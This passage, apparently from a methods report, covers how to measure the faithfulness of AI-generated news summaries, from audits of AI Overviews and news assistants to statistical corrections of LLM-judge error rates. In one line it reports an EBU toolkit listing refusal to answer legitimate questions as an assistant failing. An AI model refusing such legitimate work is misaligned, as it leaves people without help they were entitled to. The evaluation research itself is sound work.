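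Guan tested the record on 450 statements from MultiNews that people had matched to passages in at least two articles. The main comparison was with a method that selects passages before writing but doesn't merge claims across articles. A simple control always cited the two best-matching articles.

| Method | Supporting sources found | Cited sources that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 64% | 75% |
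| CAMS without merging claims | 31% | 62% |
| Passages selected before writing | 38% | 61% |
| Two best-matching articles | 57% | 55% |

CAMS found more of the supporting sources without simply citing more articles, and most of its advantage disappeared when it stopped merging claims. It still missed over a third of the supporting sources, so an auditor who used its record to decide whether "all" the articles supported a claim would often be wrong.

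On DiverseSumm, two annotators counted how often each system stated both sides of a conflict and credited each side to an article that reported it. CAMS did this for 61% of conflicts, the passage-selection method for 22%, and a model that wrote a summary with citations in one step for 18%. Guan set CAMS to report both sides whenever it found a conflict, so part of the gap may come from that setting. In one MultiNews story about a drug recall, the manufacturer blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while US regulators traced it to the company's own plant. The one-step summary mentioned only the supplier, although several of the articles contained enough information to report the dispute.

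Annotators also checked 255 claims from each system against the passages it cited. They judged 89% of CAMS's claims fully supported, compared with 82% for passage selection and 68% for the one-step model. Checking took an average of 9 seconds per claim for CAMS and 31 for the one-step model, which cited much longer passages. The annotators saw only the cited passages, so they could judge whether a passage supported a claim but would have passed an outdated figure if the passage contained it. CAMS costs about eight times as much as writing the summary in one step.

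### Tracing errors through research agents

Some systems search the web and pass information through several language models, or agents, before writing a report. One agent may summarise search results, another may turn them into notes, and an "orchestrator" may write the final text. An unsupported claim can enter at any stage.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a method to find which agent introduced an error. It starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. GPT-5 mini checks whether the last agent's inputs support the sentence and whether that agent kept the right citations. If both are true, the method follows the supporting passage back to the agent that wrote it and repeats the check. Suppose a search agent misreads the Gazette and writes "Police said the fire was started deliberately", and the orchestrator copies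 this with its citation. The orchestrator was faithful to its input, so the method attributes the error to the search agent.

The researchers tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. They also sampled the output of every agent, including output that did not reach the final report. The table shows the share of samples with a mistake.

| System | Agent working from one document | Agent writing notes from several sources |
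|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% (copied extracts) | 70.8% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% (summaries) | 46.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% (summaries) | 50.0% |

In AI-Q, agents that summarised all the documents from one search made mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. This isn't directly comparable with the 3.8% for copied extracts, because an extract can fail only by losing important context, while a written sentence can also have missing or incomplete citations. But citation mistakes don't explain the whole gap. About 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's notes were claims that the inputs didn't fully support, and these made up about 56% of all sampled sentences. The equivalent figure for MS-Agent is 43%. The agents also used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining documents.

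Many of these early mistakes never reached the reader. In AI-Q, the orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with it. An auditor who looked only at each agent's average error rate would have traced those errors to the notes instead. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes.

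On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the tracing method's verdict matched the label human annotators had agreed on 76% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 86%. The labels distinguished several types of error, so some mismatches concern the type of error rather than whether there was one.

Based on their findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when the orchestrator received extracts from single documents instead of the notes, and to 69.6% when it was instead told not to use uncited information. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so confirming either improvement would take a larger test.

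## What an error rate counts

A developer who reports a 2% error rate could mean that 2% of claims are unfaithful, that 2% of summaries contain an unfaithful claim, or that 2% of summaries contain an error serious enough to mislead someone. Each rate also depends on which summaries the developer tested. An error rate is therefore undefined until the developer specifies the unit, the population (all the summaries the rate is meant to describe) and the threshold of seriousness.

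### From claims to summaries

If each claim has a probability p of being unfaithful, and errors are independent, a summary with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Summaries with an error, 5 claims each | 20 claims each | 40 claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 55.4% |

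A developer who wants no more than 2% of 20-claim summaries to contain an error can allow only about one wrong claim in 1,000. Counting by summary also puts longer summaries at a disadvantage, but padding can lower the error rate per claim. Adding 20 trivial but correct claims to every 20-claim summary would halve that rate without removing any errors.

Errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people in an article may get five claims wrong at once. If 1% of claims are wrong, 100 summaries with 20 claims each contain 20 wrong claims, which could be spread over 20 summaries or all be in one. Suppose a tenth of articles are confusing, and a model gets 10% of its claims wrong on those and none on the rest. The model still gets 1% of claims wrong overall, but only about 9% of its summaries contain an error, half as many as if errors were independent. An auditor can't work out the share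 of summaries with errors from the share of wrong claims alone, and so has to count both.

### One in nine claims in AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The researchers used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast model to split each overview into claims and compare them with the text of the cited pages. Any cited page could count as support for a claim, even if the overview hadn't linked the page to that claim.

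Two annotators checked how Grok had split 100 overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were badly formed, and none added anything that wasn't in the overview. But Grok had left out 273 facts, about 17% of the total. In the paper's example, an overview lists ESPN among the channels showing the American football draft, and the 13 extracted claims include the other channels but not ESPN. They also give the day of the first round twice. If a missing fact is wrong, the error rate doesn't include it, and a repeated fact is counted more than once, whether it is right or wrong.

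Grok gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | They support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | They conflict with each other about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

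The last three labels make up the published rate of 11.0%. A stricter auditor might add the Vague claims, which would raise the rate to 15.4%. One Vague claim gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars, but the only source with a specific time was about the 2025 ceremony. An auditor who accepts support from at least one page might instead pass the Ambiguous claims, which would lower the rate to 9.6%.

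To test the verdicts, two annotators relabelled 100 claims, 20 from each category. They agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94). Grok's verdicts matched their final labels on 98 claims and were too lenient on the other two. Only 40 of the 100 were claims that Grok had passed, too few to estimate how many errors it missed. One of the 20 Clear verdicts was wrong. If that claim was actually unsupported, and the same is true of one in 20 Clear claims overall, the true rate would be about 4 points higher.

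The Omitted label was also tested less strictly than the others. The annotators worked from the pages that Grok had matched to each claim, and Grok was told to list no pages for an Omitted claim. Unless the annotators searched all the cited pages themselves, they could hardly have found support that Grok had missed.

Other problems raise the rate. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of citations. If those pages supported every Incorrect or Omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims about climate passed, mostly because those searches were for weather forecasts, which change by the hour. The researchers call the combined share of Incorrect and Omitted claims, 9.6%, a conservative ceiling on unfaithfulness,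 but it is a ceiling only if Grok missed few errors.

The error rate is much higher when counted by overview than by claim. Of the 7,491 overviews, 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. If every overview had the average of 13 claims and errors were independent, that share would be about 78%. The concentration of errors in some overviews probably explains much of the difference, although variation in the number of claims would also lower the share. If an overview counts as an error only when fewer than half of its claims are supported, the rate falls to 2.7%.

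### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC counted whole answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 core questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The recommended prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

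A total of 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written each one. For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could "materially mislead the reader". The published rates cover the 2,709 answers to core questions.

| Criterion | What the journalists looked for | Answers with a significant issue |
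|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Sources that support the claims, with links to them | 31% |
| Accuracy | Correct facts and quotations | 20% |
| Context | Enough information and perspectives for a non-expert | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | A clear distinction between the two | 6% |
| Editorialisation | No added opinions that seem to come from the broadcaster | 6% (of answers that used or mentioned its content) |
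| Any of these | | 45% |

If lesser issues also count, the overall rate is 81%.

Sourcing is the criterion closest to faithfulness, but an answer could also fail it for having no links. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. It had significant sourcing issues in 72%, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate of 45% would have been about 34%. On accuracy, the rates for all four assistants were between 18% and 22%.

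Accuracy here means factuality, not faithfulness. For example, when the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The last three criteria in the table go further beyond faithfulness. A companion toolkit from the EBU also lists inappropriate tone and refusal to answer legitimate questions among the failings of AI assistants.

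The journalists received written and video briefings with examples of each rating, and editorial teams then reviewed every significant issue. But the EBU reports no measure of agreement between raters, and its description of the method doesn't mention having two journalists rate the same answer independently. The review could also remove false alarms more easily than find missed errors, because it concentrated on problems already reported. Rates for individual broadcasters ranged from 26% to 67%. The EBU acknowledges that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed to this range, along with differences between languages and the sources available in them. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since the EBU was already pressing regulators to act.

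Only the BBC had taken part in an earlier round, in which it tested answers from December 2024. It found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in that round and 37% of 237 in the second. Chance would not easily explain that drop, but it could explain the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The second round used free versions of all four assistants, whereas the first had used paid versions of some. The organisers also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The improvement may therefore be partly due to easier questions.

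The 45% figure describes products from mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT still used GPT-4o. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no newer round seems to have appeared. The EBU was still citing the figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

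### Why 45% and 11% are not comparable

The two studies measured different things, so their headline figures don't show that AI Overviews are four times as reliable as AI assistants.

| | EBU and BBC | AI Overviews study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Answer | Claim |
| Population | News questions in 14 languages, mid-2025 | Trending US searches that produced an overview, spring 2026 |
| What counts as an error | A significant issue on any of several criteria | Any claim that the cited pages do not support |
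| Who judged | Journalists | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Published rate | 45% | 11.0% |

Changing only the unit, to whole overviews, reverses the order, because 58.1% of overviews contained an unsupported claim. That comparison would also be unfair, since many of those claims would be too minor for the EBU to count as a significant issue. The questions also hardly overlap. The EBU considered including AI Overviews but left them out because Google often didn't show one for questions about current news, including most of the core questions. A fair comparison would need the same questions, unit and standard for both products.

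Studies of AI Overviews also report very different rates. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HallOumi, an automated check, to compare statements in 3,474 overviews on medical topics with the pages cited for them, and found that 52.9% of the statements were unsupported. In the health category of *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, which had only 74 overviews, the rate was 5.2%. The medical study used different questions and a different check, and it looked for support only in the pages cited for each statement.

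Its rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Of the 24,060 statements, a total that includes headings, 12,175 had citations that HallOumi could check, and 6,440 of those were unsupported. That is 27% of all statements and 53% of those checked. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If these also count as failures, the rate is 67% of the checked and uncited factual statements combined.

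### Whose questions count

In the EBU and BBC study, the rate of significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% for "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" An auditor could therefore get almost any rate between those two by choosing which questions to ask.

Google has objected to audits on these grounds. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews on 1,609 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. About 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The failure rate is therefore about 9% if only wrong answers count, and 61% if correct answers without full support count too. TechSpot reported that a Google spokesperson called the testing flawed because it did not reflect how people really search. Google similarly described the test queries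 in a child safety report as "ambiguous and contrived" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). Google does not appear to have replied publicly to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

The objection is reasonable if an auditor presents a rate on benchmark questions as the rate users experience. It is weaker against the study of trending searches, because people had actually typed them. But trending searches are not typical. More than half were about sport, and the researchers acknowledge that less time-sensitive and rarer searches may be underrepresented. They also ran every search from one location, using a browser with no history. When they repeated a search on a later day and got another overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases.

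Difficult questions can still be useful for measuring how well a system resists a false premise. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, built a test from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that they put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The failure rate on such a test should not be applied to ordinary news summaries.

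### Weighting errors by harm

A plain error rate counts a wrong kick-off time and a wrong medicine dose equally. An alternative is to give each error a weight and add up the weights. Suppose that in 1,000 summaries, system A makes 20 minor errors, and system B makes four minor errors and one severe one. With a weight of 1 for minor errors and w for severe ones, A scores 20 and B scores 4 + w, so B is better only if a severe error is less than 16 times as bad as a minor one. The data can't show how much worse a severe error is, so an auditor who publishes a weighted score should also publish the number of minor and severe errors.

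The amount of text that is wrong is a poor guide to how serious an error is. In one of the BBC's examples, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but they had reopened it while his appeal was still under way. Only the timing was wrong, but the journalist who rated the answer considered it materially unfair to the police force.

Harm also depends on how many people read the error. If 10 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, the error rate is 1%. But if those 10 cover the day's biggest stories and receive 15% of all views, 15% of views are of a summary with an error. This is a realistic concern for news, because fast-moving stories attract readers and are also the ones assistants get wrong most often.

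Weighting can also make a system look better. In the AI Overviews study, health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, so giving it more weight would lower the overall error rate. But a low average does little for someone harmed by a particular answer. Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a German court has held Google liable for such answers.

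### Omissions that mislead

A summary can also mislead when its source supports every claim in it. In one answer collected by the Flemish broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024". According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. A reader would think that climate change had intensified 11% of the events studied, when the correct figure is 86%.

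A careful check might catch this error because of the word "analyzed". If ChatGPT had written that there were 219 events and that climate change had intensified 25 of them, the source would have supported both claims, but the answer would have misled readers just as much. Czech Radio found a case with no such clue. Copilot used an article about a debate between two people with opposing views on Chinese exports, but gave only one side. Checking whether the source supports each claim gives no grounds for flagging an answer like this.

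To find such omissions, an auditor has to start from the source and ask whether someone who read it would reach a different conclusion from someone who read the summary. This requires judging what is important, and careful people will sometimes disagree. An auditor should report these cases separately from unsupported claims, because reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, about twice the rate of the other assistants, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested this was because its answers were the shortest. A shorter summary has fewer claims that can be wrong, so a developer judged only on unsupported claims can improve the score by leaving out qualifications that readers need.

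## Correcting an automated error rate with human labels

An auditor who has decided what to count can run an automated check on every summary, but the share it flags will rarely equal the true error rate. If people label a sample of the same summaries, the auditor can measure the check's mistakes and correct for them. Every such correction treats the human labels as right, so the annotators' mistakes carry over into the corrected rate.

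### From the true rate to the raw rate

If r is the true share of unfaithful summaries, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

raw rate = r·d + (1 − r)·f.

Suppose 2% of summaries are unfaithful (r), and a check flags 80% of the unfaithful ones (d) and 5% of the faithful ones (f). Out of 1,000 summaries, it flags 16 of the 20 unfaithful ones and 49 of the 980 faithful ones. The raw rate of flagged summaries is 6.5%, and three quarters of the flags (49 of 65) are wrong. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of flags that are right, which medical researchers call the positive predictive value, as r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

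The check is decent, with a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, but most of its flags are wrong because faithful summaries outnumber unfaithful ones 49 to 1.

The raw rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the terms used here, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − d) and too low when it is above. For this check, the crossover is at 20%. A summarising model that made no errors would still get a raw rate of 5%.

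### Recovering the true rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for the true rate:

r = (raw rate − f) / (d − f).

In the example, (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when d and f are equal, because the denominator is zero. Such a check flags faithful and unfaithful summaries equally often, so its flags carry no information. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.75 for the example's check and 0 for one that guesses.

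The correction is exact only if the auditor knows both error rates exactly. If the false alarm rate is 5% but the auditor estimates it at 4%, the corrected rate is 3.3%. An estimate of 6% gives 0.7%, and an estimate of 7% gives −0.7%, which is impossible. Subtracting 5 points of false alarms from a raw rate of 6.5% leaves only 1.5 points, so a one-point mistake changes that remainder by two-thirds. Mistakes in the detection rate matter much less, since an estimate of 70% gives 2.3% and one of 90% gives 1.8%.

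Mistakes of this size are common. A random calibration sample of 500 summaries would contain about 490 faithful ones, and in about a third of such samples the estimated false alarm rate would be off by at least a percentage point. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, describe the same problem in surveys of COVID-19 infection. They write that the Rogan-Gladen formula often gives negative estimates and treats the test's error rates as known when researchers have only estimated them.

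### Subtracting the average mistake

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, skips the two error rates. The auditor measures how far the check's rate is from the human rate in the calibration sample, and subtracts that difference from the raw rate. Here is a slightly unlucky sample of 500 from the example, with a few more false alarms than expected:

| | People: unfaithful | People: faithful | Total |
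|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Check passes it | 2 | 460 | 462 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The check flagged 7.6% of the sample and people found 2.0% unfaithful, so the check overstated the rate by 5.6 points. Subtracting this from the check's raw rate of 6.5% for all summaries gives 0.9%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 0.5% using the same sample. The human labels alone give 2.0%, which is the correct rate.

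*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, but those intervals can still be very wide. In the example, the check is wrong about 5.3% of all summaries, whereas only 2% are unfaithful. The 500 labels therefore estimate the average mistake less precisely than they estimate the error rate directly, and the correction adds more noise than the automated verdicts remove.

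The weighted version, often called PPI++, avoids this by adjusting the human result only part of the way:

estimate = human rate + w·(raw rate − share of the calibration sample that the check flags).

A weight w of 1 gives the unweighted method, and a weight of 0 gives the human rate alone. The best weight depends on how closely the check's verdicts match the human labels, and is about 0.24 in the example. The estimate from the unlucky sample is then 2.0% + 0.24 × (6.5% − 7.6%), or 1.7%. If the check provides no information, the best weight is 0 and the method uses only the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes unstable.

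### Choosing which summaries to label

In a random sample of 500 summaries, the check will have flagged only about 33. An auditor can instead label a fixed number of flagged summaries and a fixed number of unflagged ones, a design known as stratified labelling. The estimate weights each group by its share of all summaries:

estimate = raw rate × (share of labelled flagged summaries that are unfaithful) + (1 − raw rate) × (share of labelled unflagged summaries that are unfaithful).

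In the example, about 24.6% of flagged summaries and 0.43% of unflagged ones are unfaithful, so the two parts of the formula are 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points, which add up to 2.0%. A poor check makes the two groups more alike, but the formula still works because people judge both groups.

The table compares all these methods when the auditor has 500 human labels and an unlimited number of automated verdicts. The margins use the normal approximation, with variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and the standard formula for stratified samples.

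| Method | 95% margin with 500 human labels | Human labels needed for a margin of ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.6 points | 13,600 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±2.0 points | 7,800 |
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 points | 3,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±1.1 points | 2,500 |
| Half the labels on flagged summaries, half on unflagged | ±0.8 points | 1,400 |

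Two of the four ways of using the check are worse than ignoring it. More automated verdicts would not help, since the table already assumes an unlimited supply. With only 10,000, the Rogan-Gladen margin would be ±2.7 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the human labels, and the most effective way to reduce it is to better choose which summaries people label.

The even split is close to the best one, which would be about 160 flagged and 340 unflagged summaries. Labelling mostly flagged summaries is a mistake, even though they contain most of the errors. With 450 flagged and 50 unflagged summaries, the margin would be ±1.7 points, wider than with a plain random sample. An auditor who labelled only flagged summaries would find 1.6 points of the 2% error rate and could not estimate how much the check had missed. The even split narrows the margin only if the check is reasonably good.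 If the detection rate were 40%, the margin would be ±1.3 points, slightly wider than with human labels alone.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested stratified labelling on a task close to faithfulness. Nineteen systems had each answered the same 1,000 questions and cited evidence, and people had judged whether the evidence supported each answer. The researchers hid these human labels, revealed 250 per system, and measured how closely each method's estimate matched the result from the full set of labels. For stratified labelling, they sorted the answers into ten groups by an automated support score and drew labels from each group in proportion to its size. For most systems, estimates from a plain random sample had 1.5 to 3 times the mean squared error of estimates from this design.

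Correcting the result with the scores afterwards added little. The best possible linear correction, calculated from human labels that a real auditor wouldn't have, reduced the error by only a further 1.5% to 5.3%. The reason is clearest for a check that returns only yes or no. All the flagged summaries have the same verdict, so once the auditor has separated them from the rest, the verdicts add no information. In the example, labelling the two groups in proportion to their size gives the same ±1.1 points as weighted prediction-powered inference.

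Liu and colleagues then gave more labels to the groups where the scores suggested more uncertainty. The effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in squared error for one system to a 71.7% increase for another. In the worst case, the automated scores for the top group were almost 1, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, although people had found only 77% of its answers supported. An auditor who trusts an automated judge's high scores could likewise label too few of the summaries that received them.

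Using some of the labels in a pilot to decide where the rest should go did not solve the problem. The most successful version, which averaged the pilot's allocation with the one based on scores, gave better estimates than the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with labels in proportion to group size and adding complications only when evidence shows that they help.

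A judge's reported confidence can be used to group responses without a separate score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses it to sort responses into groups of equal size. However, smaller groups have fewer labels each. In one test by Liu and colleagues, spreading 100 labels over 40 groups left 30 of them with only two labels each, and using 20 groups gave better estimates.

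### Exact intervals for rare errors

The margins in the table are too narrow for errors this rare. They rely on the normal approximation, which assumes that the estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, and that the sample contains enough errors to show how much the results vary. Exact intervals, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval, use the binomial distribution directly. If 10 of 500 randomly chosen summaries are unfaithful, the approximation gives a range of 0.8% to 3.2%, and the exact interval is 1.0% to 3.6%.

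The problem is worse with the even split, where the auditor should expect to find about one unfaithful summary among the 250 unflagged ones. In a third of audits, the auditor will find none, and the normal approximation will then put the check's misses at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. If the auditor finds one, the exact 95% interval for unflagged summaries extends to 2.2%, so missed errors could account for up to 2.1 percentage points of the overall rate. Combining this with an exact interval for the flagged group gives an overall range of roughly 1.5% to 3.7%.

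The lower end is better than with 500 random labels, but the upper end is no better. A developer who claims an error rate of no more than 2% needs a low upper end, which depends mainly on how many unflagged summaries people have read.

The Rogan-Gladen formula has no simple exact confidence interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that applying the Clopper-Pearson interval and two similar ones to it requires treating the test's error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for estimated error rates, but it uses a normal approximation and performs poorly.

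Lee and colleagues use an improved confidence interval, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, this interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whereas an interval around the raw rate almost never did. But the calibration sample in the main simulations had 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses. If 2% of summaries are unfaithful, an auditor would have to label about 5,000 randomly chosen summaries to find 100 unfaithful ones.

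### When a judge beats human labels

An auditor who has to pay for human labels anyway could simply report the rate they show. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise answer than the same number of human labels used directly, assuming unlimited automated verdicts. For large samples it is

r(1 − r)(d − f)² ≥ (1 − r)·f(1 − f) + r·d(1 − d).

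The left side is large when the true rate is near 50% and the check separates the two groups well. To beat human labels, a judge that is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful items needs to be right about 85% of the time if half the items are unfaithful, and about 98% of the time if 2% are. At that 2% rate, the check in the example, which detects 80% of unfaithful items, would need a false alarm rate below about 0.9% instead of 5%.

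Lee and colleagues estimated these rates for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on which of two chatbot responses is better. None of the judges met the condition for any true rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a similar but easier benchmark. Neither benchmark measures faithfulness, and win rates are usually much closer to 50% than a good summarising model's error rate is, so these results probably overstate how useful the judges would be to an auditor.

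The condition is more awkward when the aim is to show that a rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a raw rate, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In the example, a limit of 2% corresponds to a raw rate of 6.5%. With 500 random human labels and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system, the pass mark falls to about 4.9%. But a summarising model that never made an error would have a raw rate of 5%, so it would fail this test more than half the time. The same model would always pass a test that used the human labels directly, because that test would allow up to four errors in 500 at the same level of risk.

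In experiments that included toxic comments and unsafe responses, the test by Feng and colleagues clearly beat human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference usually did even better. The synthetic experiment used a limit of 25%, where false alarms matter far less than at 2%. The researchers warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and they suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for future versions.

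Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, unweighted prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The weighted version is at least as precise as either, and no other well-behaved method can be more precise with the same randomly chosen labels. Stratified labelling can do better because it changes which labels the auditor collects. In simulations with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, weighted intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than unweighted ones. With the weakest judge, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted ones. The lowest true rate in the simulations was 10%.

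They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random 10% of the votes served as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the weighted method, 35 to 44 for the unweighted one, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

This supports the theoretical ranking, but the judges apparently contributed nothing useful. Each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 human labels, yet by the ordinary formula those labels alone would have given an interval at most 26 points wide. The lack of benefit is plausible because the judges' Youden's J values were only 0.14 to 0.46.

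### Small calibration samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers practical advice for evaluations with few human labels. An auditor can predict how much a judge will help from the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, ρ². If people label m of N items, weighted prediction-powered inference is about as precise as

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

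human labels would be without the judge. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which gave an average gain of about 1.6 times in his simulations. Below 0.2, he considers the judge not worth using.

The check in the example has a ρ² of only 0.18, even though its verdicts match the human labels for 94.7% of summaries. With the check, 500 human labels are worth about as much as 610 without it. To reach Arawjo's threshold of 0.4 with the same detection rate, the check would need a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. But that threshold was designed for randomly chosen labels, and the even split in the example makes better use of the same check.

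Arawjo also recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each system or condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. These samples are large enough for comparing average scores but too small for measuring rare errors. If 2% of summaries are unfaithful, more than half of random samples of 30 will contain no unfaithful summaries. With such a sample, the auditor could not estimate the detection rate, and the exact 95% interval for the error rate would extend to almost 12%.

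He also advises, at any sample size, using items outside the calibration sample to adjust a judge's prompt. Otherwise, the judge will look better on the calibration sample than on everything else, and the correction will be too small. Rewording the prompt after reading through the disagreements is enough to cause this.

The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, comparing two systems by a judge's raw ratings was most likely to show a false difference when agreement was "almost perfect", at around 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures. This is probably because a consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when there is little random noise to hide it. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still produced false differences about 37% of the time.

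### When the summarising model changes

Human labels are expensive, so a developer who releases a new summarising model will want to reuse the old calibration sample. Correction methods differ in which quantity they assume is the same for both models, so whether reuse works depends on the method and on what has changed.

The table uses the old model from the example, which has a true error rate of 2%. On that model's summaries, the check has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The auditor runs the check on the new model's summaries but corrects the result with human labels of the old model's summaries. The calculations ignore chance variation. The three right-hand columns show the estimated error rates of three possible new models.

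| Method | What has to stay the same | More errors of the same kind (true rate 6%) | More false alarms, at 7% (true rate 2%) | Subtler errors, of which the check detects 40% (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, uncorrected | | 9.5% | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Detection rate and false alarm rate | 6.0% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | The check's average mistake | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
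| Prediction-powered inference, best weight, or stratified labelling | Shares of flagged and unflagged summaries that are unfaithful | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Human labels alone | True error rate | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Rogan-Gladen is the least precise method in the earlier comparison, but it is the only one that correctly estimates the first new model's error rate. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for the method. When they fixed the true accuracy of the tested responses at 50% and varied accuracy in the calibration sample from 25% to 75%, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased. The other methods depend on how common errors are in the calibration sample, so they pull the new model's estimate towards the old model's rate. In the table, the weighted method gives 2.7% for a model that makes errors in 6% of its summaries.

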